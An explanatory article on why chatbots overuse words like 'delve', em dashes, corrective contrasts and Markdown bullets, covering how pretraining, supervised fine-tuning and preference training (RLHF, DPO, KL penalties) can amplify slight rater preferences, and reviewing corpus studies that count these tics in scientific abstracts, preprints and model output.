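# Why chatbots overuse bullet points, em dashes and words like "delve"

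## What the tics are and how a chatbot acquires a style

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge collections of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Their answers have a manner that many readers now recognise at a glance, and it consists largely of tics. A tic is a word, punctuation mark, construction or format that a model uses far more often than comparable human writing does. Here is an invented answer to someone who asked whether a diary is worth the trouble:

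> Keeping a diary isn't just about recording your day — it's about understanding yourself. Let's delve into the key benefits:
>
> - **Clarity:** Writing helps you navigate intricate emotions — and notice patterns you might otherwise miss.
> - **Memory:** Small details fade quickly — a diary preserves them.
> - **Consistency:** A few lines a day can foster a lasting habit.
>
> Ultimately, the best diary is not the most polished one, but the one you actually keep.

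The advice is sensible and the grammar is fine. The tics sit at four levels: words, punctuation, sentence patterns and page format.

Chatbots overuse words such as "delve", "navigate", "intricate" and "foster". Such words tend to be semi-formal, with a corporate or academic sound, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. They are slightly off in register, the variety of language suited to a situation. Few people, for example, would mention "intricate emotions" to a friend who asked about diaries. Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) introduced the term "focal word" for a word whose sudden rise in scientific abstracts is probably due to language models. To qualify, the word must have become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024 with no obvious explanation in science or world events (which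 rules out "omicron"), and ChatGPT must use it significantly more in abstracts than human authors do.

The punctuation tic is the em dash, which appears three times in about seventy words. The sentence pattern is the corrective contrast ("not X but Y"), which denies one description in order to assert another. The answer both opens and closes with one. Rhetoricians call the figure epanorthosis, a classical term that also covers milder self-corrections such as "he is good, indeed excellent". Boggia (2026) recounts in *Artificial Epanorthosis* that Cicero and Quintilian catalogued it.

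The bullets and bold labels come from Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type that is common on the web and in chatbot output. A hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet, and two asterisks on either side of a word make it bold. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) describes how John Gruber published Markdown in 2004 for people writing web pages, and how GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit adopted it. A model produces the hyphens and asterisks the same way it produces words, and the chat window then displays them as bullets and bold type. A model can therefore pick up formatting habits in training the same ways it picks up habits of wording.

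It helps to keep the levels separate because an explanation for "delve" may not explain bullet points. The levels also differ in how easy they are to count. A program can find every "delve" and every em dash by searching for the characters, but a search for "not" followed by "but" also returns many sentences that contain no correction. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of categories that includes routine praise and canned reassurance, which have more to do with how a chatbot treats its user than with how it writes.

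### A tic is a rate

No single word or mark in the diary answer is a mistake. A tic exists only as a rate, measured against a human baseline that somebody has to choose. Boggia makes the comparison explicit for the corrective contrast with an index:

$$\text{index for a genre} = \frac{\text{model's rate in that genre}}{\text{human rate in that genre}}$$

An index of 1 means that the model uses the rhetorical figure as often as people do, and anything well above 1 is a tic. In a made-up example, a model asked for travel writing produces 12 corrective contrasts per 10,000 words. If human guidebooks contain 4, the index is 3. If the same text is compared with sermons that contain 12, the index is 1 and the contrasts no longer count as a tic.

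The measured excess therefore depends on the baseline. Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing, quoted in FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025), says only that em dashes are more common in model output than in nonprofessional human text of the same genre. The excess might be much smaller compared with professional essayists' writing, since human use of the dash varies widely by author and genre, as Freeburg points out. Wu and colleagues ask for a baseline with a similar purpose and audience. Boggia adds that the human text should, where possible, predate the spread of chatbots, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose may begin to write like it. A rate also means little without the model's name and a date, because the tics have changed since 2023.

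A rate also fails to distinguish the uses a passage needs from those it could do without, as *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) argues. Its example is the sentence "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", which means that reading and writing files is slowing the computer down, rather than the processor. If the user has just said that a faster processor did not help, the correction is useful. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the sentence rejects an idea that no one held. If the answer has already ruled the processor out, the sentence is repetitive. Wu and colleagues address this concern by defining a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the moment requires. That definition is probably closer to what annoys readers, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to judge every use in its context, so most research on the subject has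 relied on frequency.

### The stages of training

A chatbot acquires its style in several steps, and different people's habits can enter at each of them.

Training starts with prediction. The developer collects a corpus, a very large body of text drawn mainly from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

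$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text and not yet made into a chatbot. It continues text and has no settled habit of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. A chatbot given the same words names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

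During pretraining, a model learns from the writing of everyone in the corpus, in proportions that the developer sets by choosing and filtering sources. Freeburg argues that quality filters tend to favour sites where people write in Markdown. Boggia points to advertising copy and motivational posts, where corrective contrasts are common, but concedes that nobody has measured how much this material matters. Taste affects this stage only indirectly, through the filters. A base model can also write in many registers, depending on the preceding text, so pretraining alone does not explain why a chatbot has a single voice.

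Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes each step for the Olmo 3 models, which followed a common order: supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then further reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on a collection of questions with good answers, which it learns to reproduce. In early chatbots, much of this material came from annotators, people whom developers or their contractors pay to write or compare model answers for training. When annotators write example answers, the model is trained on their vocabulary and punctuation. Lambert reports that answers generated by stronger models have since largely replaced human ones at this stage, except for some of the hardest problems. Where that is so, the new model learns from an older model's prose, including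 any tics it has. Human taste still influences which questions are chosen and the rules for discarding bad answers.

In the next stage, a judge sees two or more answers to the same question and marks the better one, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers usually reduce to a simple choice before training. The records of these choices are called preference data. Annotators at this stage choose between passages written by a model and need not write anything themselves, so their own English can affect the result only through what they like or find natural. Much of the work is repetitive and badly paid, and companies often outsource it to the Global South, as the Reuters Institute notes. Other people's taste also matters, since someone at the developer writes the instructions annotators follow, and some products collect choices from ordinary users.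 The judge may also be another language model, in which case its biases replace a person's.

Developers then train the chatbot on the preference data by one of two main routes. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model towards answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a separate model that learns from preference data to give any answer a score, so that answers like the chosen ones come out higher than answers like the rejected ones. The chatbot writes answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a charge:

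$$\text{average score} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the current chatbot and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of RLHF. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the answers the chatbot now gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. An answer that is now twice as probable contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the chatbot close to its earlier style, while a small one lets it move far from that style for a little extra score.

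The newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on preference data without a separate reward model. It uses the pairs directly to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and it too measures the change from the starting model. Lambert describes it as a way to solve the same problem as RLHF with fewer components.

Both routes use preferences for whole answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning teaches particular tokens, one after another. The record of a preference doesn't show whether the judge chose the answer for its facts or its tidy bullets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, stresses that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. A tic that RLHF amplifies must therefore have appeared at least occasionally beforehand.

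Many recent models get further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as math problems or programs that must pass a test. The reward depends on whether the result is right, so it doesn't directly reflect anyone's taste in prose.

### Five proposed causes

The main explanations of the tics differ in which of these steps they hold responsible, and each implies something that a researcher could check.

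| Proposed cause | How it would produce a tic | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the pretraining corpus | The model learns the habit from the text it predicts | The tic should appear in base models |
| Annotators' dialect | Annotators write or choose what is normal in their own variety of English | The tic should follow who did the annotating |
| Imitation of educated prose | Raters take a polished manner as a sign of a good answer | Raters should prefer text with the tic when the content is equal |
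| Rewarded formatting | Preference data teach the reward model to value lists and bold type | Reward models should score formatted answers higher when the content is equal |
| Reused model outputs | Answers from one model become training text for another | The tic should spread beyond the setting that first rewarded it |

Raters may prefer answers containing "delve" because the word is common in their dialect or because it sounds like educated prose. One version of the dialect hypothesis, which Juzek and Ward discuss, holds that "delve" is more common in varieties such as Nigerian English, and that annotators who speak them passed it on. If so, the chatbot would have picked up different words had its developers hired annotators elsewhere. If raters are instead drawn to educated prose, those from any country should show the preference. Juzek told the Reuters Institute that people used to infer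 good content from good form too quickly, and a rater in a hurry has good reason to do the same. Comparing how raters from several countries judge the same pairs of answers would help to tell the two explanations apart.

The predictions about raters and reward models apply only when the answers being compared have the same content. Answers with lists are often longer and may cover more ground, so a high score is weak evidence of a preference for lists unless the same answer is also scored without the list. Lambert names length and formatting among the known biases of preference data. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) conjectures that the corrective contrast may be a side effect of the same kind. If so, the explanation would cover sentence patterns as well as page format.

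Reuse is the hardest of the five to isolate. If raters reward a phrase in cheerful small talk and the developer later uses those conversations as example answers for the next model, the phrase can turn up in legal summaries, where no rater chose it. Reuse also complicates the test for the pretraining corpus. Chatbot text is now common on the web, so a recent base model may show a tic because its corpus contains the output of older chatbots. Testing an older base model reduces this problem.

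Juzek and Ward list other possible causes, including model architecture and the algorithms that developers use. They observe that even if one of these were responsible, it would still be unclear why the models overuse these particular words rather than others.

All five causes can be partly true, and Juzek and Ward think several factors probably contribute. Freeburg's account of the em dash combines two of them. In this account, pretraining on Markdown gives the model a mild tendency to use dashes, and raters who like well-organized prose then strengthen it. If that is right, base models should already use em dashes, and raters should prefer the version of an answer that contains them.

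## How a slight preference can become a frequent tic

Raters could strengthen a model's habit of using dashes, as Freeburg supposes they do, without liking dashes very much. The standard theory of preference training predicts that a preference too small for any one rater to notice can multiply how often a model uses a phrase. The size of the effect depends on a few quantities that researchers can only partly determine.

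### From a preference to a reward

To train a reward model, a developer needs a rule that links raters' choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their rewards, written $r$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

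The rule also works in reverse, from a percentage to a gap. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that people preferred scientific abstracts with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. The corresponding gap is

$$\log \frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

It would take about 1,700 comparisons to distinguish this preference from chance with the usual 95% confidence, so a rater would hardly notice it. A model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons could still learn it.

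The gap doesn't show why raters split. The Bradley–Terry model assigns 0.096 whether they are all almost indifferent or 52.4% of them love the words and the rest can't stand them.

### From a reward to a frequency

RLHF looks for the chatbot with the highest average score after the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO:

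$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

In this formula $y$ is an answer to a given question and $\pi^*$ is the best possible chatbot by this measure. $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers to that question add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its reward. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes $Z$:

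$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose A and B are two versions of a sentence, and raters prefer A 52.4% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6. At β = 0.05, they rise by a factor of about 6.8, because halving β squares the factor. A second round of training at β = 0.1, starting from the tuned model, would have the same effect as halving β. The next table shows the effect on how often the model picks A.

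| Share of A before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 87% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 23% | 43% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 99.3% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the rate of any real tic, partly because the right value of β is unclear. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range, while *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 would make the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as a rival that was equally probable before preference training. The large companies keep the details of their preference training secret, as Juzek and Ward complain, so outsiders don't know the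 value used for ChatGPT.

The 52.4% also reflects the combined effect of many words, because the two versions of each abstract differed in many places. A single word therefore probably accounted for much less than 0.096. If five words contributed equally to the gap, each would account for about 0.019, and its odds would rise by a factor of only 1.2 at β = 0.1 and 1.5 at β = 0.05.

Finally, the formula describes the end point of perfect training, which real training doesn't reach because developers stop after a limited number of steps and their reward models are imperfect. For DPO, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the optimum isn't defined when the data contain too few comparisons. Finished models also appear to stop well short of the end point. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by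 16 models and found that they relied heavily on a small set of stock words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs. Yet every model also produced a long tail of more varied poems, which would be rare under the probabilities in the table's β = 0.01 column.

### Does the KL penalty help or hurt?

Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few highly probable answers when many others would do. Rafailov and colleagues present the KL penalty as a protection against mode collapse, but Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for it. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% the other, a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either will give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time once it is trained to the optimum with a penalty weight of β = 0.1.

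They apply the same reasoning to synonyms. A person who doesn't care which of two synonyms they use will choose more or less at random, but the optimal chatbot would use one of them nearly always. They connect this to the sudden rise of ChatGPT's favourite words in academic papers. Strictly, the argument requires some preference for one word, since an exactly even split wouldn't change the odds. With a small enough β, though, almost any preference is enough to produce the effect.

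Other theoretical work identifies reward maximisation itself as a cause. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem that, with no KL penalty, the optimal chatbot always gives the single highest-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that the penalty preserves some of the starting model's variety, but it somewhat reduces accuracy on the training tasks.

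I think these accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they measure the penalty against different alternatives.

The penalty preserves more variety than training without one, but any β below 1 still exaggerates the majority's view instead of reproducing raters' divided tastes in proportion. At β = 1, a 52.4% preference would turn an even choice into a 52.4 to 47.6 split, but a penalty that heavy would also stop the chatbot from learning much else. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts, one that encourages variety and one that keeps the model near its starting behaviour, so that developers can set them separately.

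### When raters like what is familiar

In the examples so far, raters liked one wording for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general taste, which they call typicality bias: people favour text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. A base model gives such text a high probability, so they use that probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

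$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term, $u(y)$, is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. (A noise term that is the same for every answer to a question cancels out.) Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the second term into $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The optimum already contains one factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the powers add:

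$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta} \, e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

If α is positive, the power is above 1, and training sharpens the starting distribution by shifting probability from uncommon answers to common ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. Suppose the starting model uses two equally useful phrasings 60% and 40% of the time, and raters favor the first only because it is more familiar. After training, the split is $0.6^6$ to $0.4^6$, or about 92 to 8.

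Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but those pairs were not matched for correctness, and GPT-4 judged the answers in one dataset. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so better writing may explain some of the apparent preference for familiarity.

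The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the power is then 1.06, and the 60/40 split hardly changes. At β = 0.01, the power is 1.57, which gives about 65 to 35. The evidence for a bias towards familiar text is decent, but it doesn't establish sharpening as strong as in the 92 to 8 example.

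Preference training doesn't account for all the lost variety either. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems differed in meaning at successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so the model had lost more than half of its original variety before it was trained on any preference data. Results from other models differ. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a finding by Liu that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO reduces it, while *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

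### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. In creative writing, the technique made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. On Tulu 3, it kept the diversity of poems at around 30% after DPO.

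Much of the benefit may come from just asking for several answers. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for a list scored 2.93 and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested verbalized sampling on questions with many valid answers and found it about as good as a plain request for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%.

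More varied content also doesn't guarantee fewer tics. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote when asked directly, and all three begin with the disappearance of a woman named Elara. The three from verbalized sampling have different plots: a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ's collapse. But the DJ's music ends with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence", and the story about the star contains a similar contrast. Three stories are weak evidence, but they show how a sentence pattern can survive even when a measure of diversity based on meaning improves.

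### Rare words need a reward of their own

Sharpening can explain why a common phrasing displaces the alternatives, but not why a rare one becomes common. Suppose the starting model chooses "delve" 2% of the time and "examine" the other 98%. Raising both probabilities to the power of 6 would nearly eliminate "delve". GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if the two words earn equal rewards, training leaves their odds unchanged, however small β is. "Delve" can gain on "examine" only if something about it earns extra reward.

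GX-Chen and colleagues also work out how much extra a rare answer needs to draw level with a common one:

$$r(\text{rare}) - r(\text{common}) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{common})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rare})}$$

If the starting model chooses a word once in 1,000 times, the gap needed for it to be chosen half the time is 0.69 at β = 0.1, which means that raters would have to prefer it about 67% of the time. At β = 0.01, a 52% preference would be enough. A word can become a tic without being chosen half the time. To become 25 times as frequent, a very rare word needs a preference of about 58% at β = 0.1. The formula is least dependable for such words under DPO, because DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the starting probability is small, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

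Whether a word is rare depends on the context and on the starting model. "Intricate" is uncommon in English as a whole but may be a likely choice in a scientific abstract. The starting model has also usually gone through supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so it may already use a word often if the fine-tuning examples were full of it, perhaps because an older chatbot wrote them. Sharpening could then make the word even more common. To decide between the two explanations for a particular tic, researchers need to know how often the model used it in the same kind of text before preference training.

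### Sampling settings and tokenisation

A chatbot's style also depends on how the software picks each token. The software raises the probability of every possible next token to the power $1/t$, where $t$ is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60/40 choice between two tokens becomes 69/31. A low temperature can therefore exaggerate a common phrasing, much as typicality bias does, but it can't make a rare token more likely than a common one at any given step.

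Temperature is unlikely to be the main cause even of the lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that variety is already lost in the model's raw scores for the next token, before any sampling setting is applied. Raising the temperature doesn't restore it well, either. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but one still featured Dr. Amelia and broke down into nonsense and scraps of computer code.

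Juzek and Ward found that the chat version of Llama 3.2 used many of the suspect words far more often than the base version. Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, can't produce that difference alone, because both versions split ordinary text in the same way. It might still favour words that take fewer tokens to write, and it could affect which words training can easily promote. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in their sets of tokens and compare the words they use.

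## Counting the tics in published text and in model output

The theory applies equally to any word, so researchers have to count to find out which tics exist and how large they are. They count in published writing and in text they generate themselves. Published writing shows how English changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but nobody knows which passages a chatbot wrote. Generated text comes from a known model, but it may differ from what people get when they use that model for their own work.

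### Excess words in scientific abstracts

The largest count of published text borrows a method from epidemiology. During the COVID pandemic, statisticians estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) makes the same comparison for word use in 15.1 million English abstracts, published from 2010 to 2024, from the biomedical database PubMed.

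For each word, they calculated the share $p$ of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then extended the trend between 2021 and 2022 to get an expected share $q$ for 2024. They left out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it.

$$q_{2024} = p_{2022} + 2\max(p_{2022} - p_{2021},\ 0)$$

The maximum keeps the projection flat for a declining word, which makes the estimated excess conservative. Suppose a word appears in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022. Its expected share for 2024 is 1.6%. If the real share is 4%, the excess gap is 2.4 percentage points and the excess ratio is 2.5.

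The ratio picks out rare words, such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores", which appeared in nearly 14 times as many. The gap picks out common ones, such as "potential" (5.2 percentage points above the projection) and "crucial" (3.7 points). In all, 454 words passed the thresholds for 2024. The highest count in the pandemic years was 190, in 2021. The pandemic's excess words were almost all about subject matter, like the drug name "remdesivir". Of the 2024 words, 379 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. It's hard to think of a new research topic that would explain a surge in a style word like "notably".

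The same figures give a minimum for how many abstracts chatbots have processed. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and chatbots are the only reason, then they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share could be higher because a chatbot can rewrite an abstract without using that word. Looking for several words at once raises the minimum. Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words, and separately those with at least one of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights". These shares were 13.6 and 13.4 points higher than expected. The average gives their main result, that language models processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. A preprint of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), used 14 million abstracts and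 put the minimum at 10%.

The minimum was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting the words that sound wrong, so the gap doesn't have to mean that British researchers use chatbots less. The method also can't distinguish a "crucial" written by a chatbot from one written by a researcher who picked up the word by reading chatbot prose. Kobak and colleagues expect this indirect effect to be much smaller and slower, but to the extent that it happens, 13.5% is too high for a strict minimum.

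Other counts suggest that chatbots are the most likely source of most of the change. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) examined whether the suspect words occur in the same papers. Across the full texts of biomedical papers, the correlation between "underscore" and "delve" rose from 0.018 in 2022 to 0.311 in 2024. Words that became popular separately would be less likely to appear together.

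Some words have also become rarer. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) found that "is" and "are" had been stable for years in abstracts on arXiv, a large repository of papers posted before peer review, but that both fell by more than 10% in 2023. Kobak and colleagues couldn't have found this because they looked only for increases and only at words of four letters or more.

### How Juzek and Ward chose the focal words

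A word's rise in published text doesn't prove that any model overuses it, so Juzek and Ward added a direct test. They began with about 7,300 words that became significantly more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024. They worked down from the largest percentage increases, each independently striking out words whose rise had an obvious explanation, and stopped when they had kept 50.

They then took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and asked ChatGPT-3.5 to summarise each in a couple of sentences and write a new abstract of about 200 words from each summary. This procedure was their guess at how researchers used the chatbot when it couldn't take in a whole paper. The focal words are the 21 of the 50 that were significantly more common in the resulting 9,953 abstracts than in the originals. The test is useful because some words surge for reasons unrelated to chatbots. "Mash", for example,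 became ten times as common with no obvious explanation, but ChatGPT isn't known for overusing it.

The number 21 depends on the decision to stop at 50 candidates, so it isn't an estimate of how many words ChatGPT overuses. The list also describes only one model. Kobak and colleagues avoid that limitation by not generating any text, but they can't tell which chatbot, if any, is responsible for a given word.

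### Em dashes in medical preprints

PubMed is useless for counting em dashes because it replaces most typographic punctuation with plainer characters. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, found none there and turned to medRxiv, a health sciences preprint server whose files preserve the dash. Czuma registered the analysis plan before computing the results, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. Czuma checked whether each preprint's Discussion section, where authors interpret their results in continuous prose, contained at least one em dash.

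Among 69,632 preprints from 2020 to 2025, the share rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% after it. Most of the increase came late in that period, according to the yearly figures.

| Year | Discussion sections with an em dash |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 20.3% |

In the first four months of 2026, the share was 20.9%, so the rise may have levelled off.

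The plan included two tests that could have undermined the result. In the first, Czuma split the period before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date in mid-2021 and found a difference of only 0.13 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, so dash use wasn't already rising. In the second, Czuma counted dashes in the acknowledgments and data availability statements, which few people would bother to polish with a chatbot. If medRxiv's software had started inserting dashes, they would have appeared there too, but the share rose only from 0.22% to 0.46% in the acknowledgments and stayed near zero in the data statements.

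In 2025, 32.1% of preprints whose authors declared help from AI had an em dash in the Discussion, against 19.9% of the rest. This comparison wasn't in the registered plan. The gap between actual users and non-users is probably larger, since many users don't declare their use and the program that searched for declarations made mistakes.

Dash use barely changed in 2023, even though the excess words were already spreading through abstracts. Czuma's preferred explanation is that researchers adopted chatbots gradually as the tools improved. But slow adoption should have delayed the words as well as the dashes, so the chatbots' own punctuation probably also changed between 2023 and 2025.

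### The decline of "delve"

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked words in 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024 and found that "delve" and "showcasing" peaked between January and March 2024. Use of the best-known chatbot words began to fall in April, just after Liang and colleagues published two widely cited papers that named "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and several others as signs of chatbot use. Use of "significant", which Geng and Trotta had flagged in a paper with far fewer citations, kept rising.

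Geng and Trotta conclude that researchers kept using chatbots but avoided the words that had become embarrassing. Nobody would suspect a chatbot because of "significant", so researchers kept using it. They can also avoid a word without editing by hand. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", it used those words less but didn't drop them completely.

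Leiter and colleagues had suggested instead that OpenAI's new model, GPT-4o, wrote differently. Geng and Trotta reply that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, too late to explain a fall that began in April. This is a good argument about how the decline started, but a weaker one about the following months, when a new model and embarrassed authors could both have contributed. The steady rise of "significant" doesn't settle the matter, because a new model could also have used one word less often and the other as much as before.

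The pattern extends well beyond a few famous words. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) examined the 100 words whose frequency in computer science abstracts had changed most improbably over each three-year window. Far more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier windows. The researchers couldn't tell whether authors or newer models caused the fall. In either case, a fall in "delve" isn't evidence that people use chatbots less, and estimates of chatbot use based on a fixed list of words will become less reliable as the list ages.

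### What the chatbots of 2026 overuse

Studying text taken directly from chatbots avoids the effects of authors' editing. In July 2026, *The Economist* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its articles from summaries, without consulting the web, and compared the results with the originals. The whole collection contained 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. The magazine also compared the chatbots' versions with American journalism and excerpts from bestselling novels, to avoid mistaking its house style for human writing in general. *How to spot AI writing*, as the article was titled when syndicated in the Hindustan Times, reports that the chatbots no longer "delve". They now overuse long words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs ("expansion" from "expand").

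Claude was the only chatbot that used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used the fewest in the comparison. The chatbots also used fewer commas and semicolons than people. A reader who still looks for "delve" and dashes would therefore fail to recognize most of what ChatGPT wrote in mid-2026.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports a larger comparison by Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies appear in search results. Graphite's researchers collected about 10,000 human articles that predate ChatGPT and had nine models write on the same topics, which produced 90,000 more. The models saw only summaries of the originals, so they couldn't copy the wording. Graphite defines a "tell" as a word, phrase or sentence frame that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers, and it found nearly 13,000 of them. About 65% belonged to just one family of models. The firm has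 published the articles and counts, so others can check them.

| Model | Em dashes compared with human articles | A characteristic tell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% fewer | "rather than" |
| Claude Opus 5 | about as many | "single most" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | almost none | "this matters" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | far fewer | "furthermore" |

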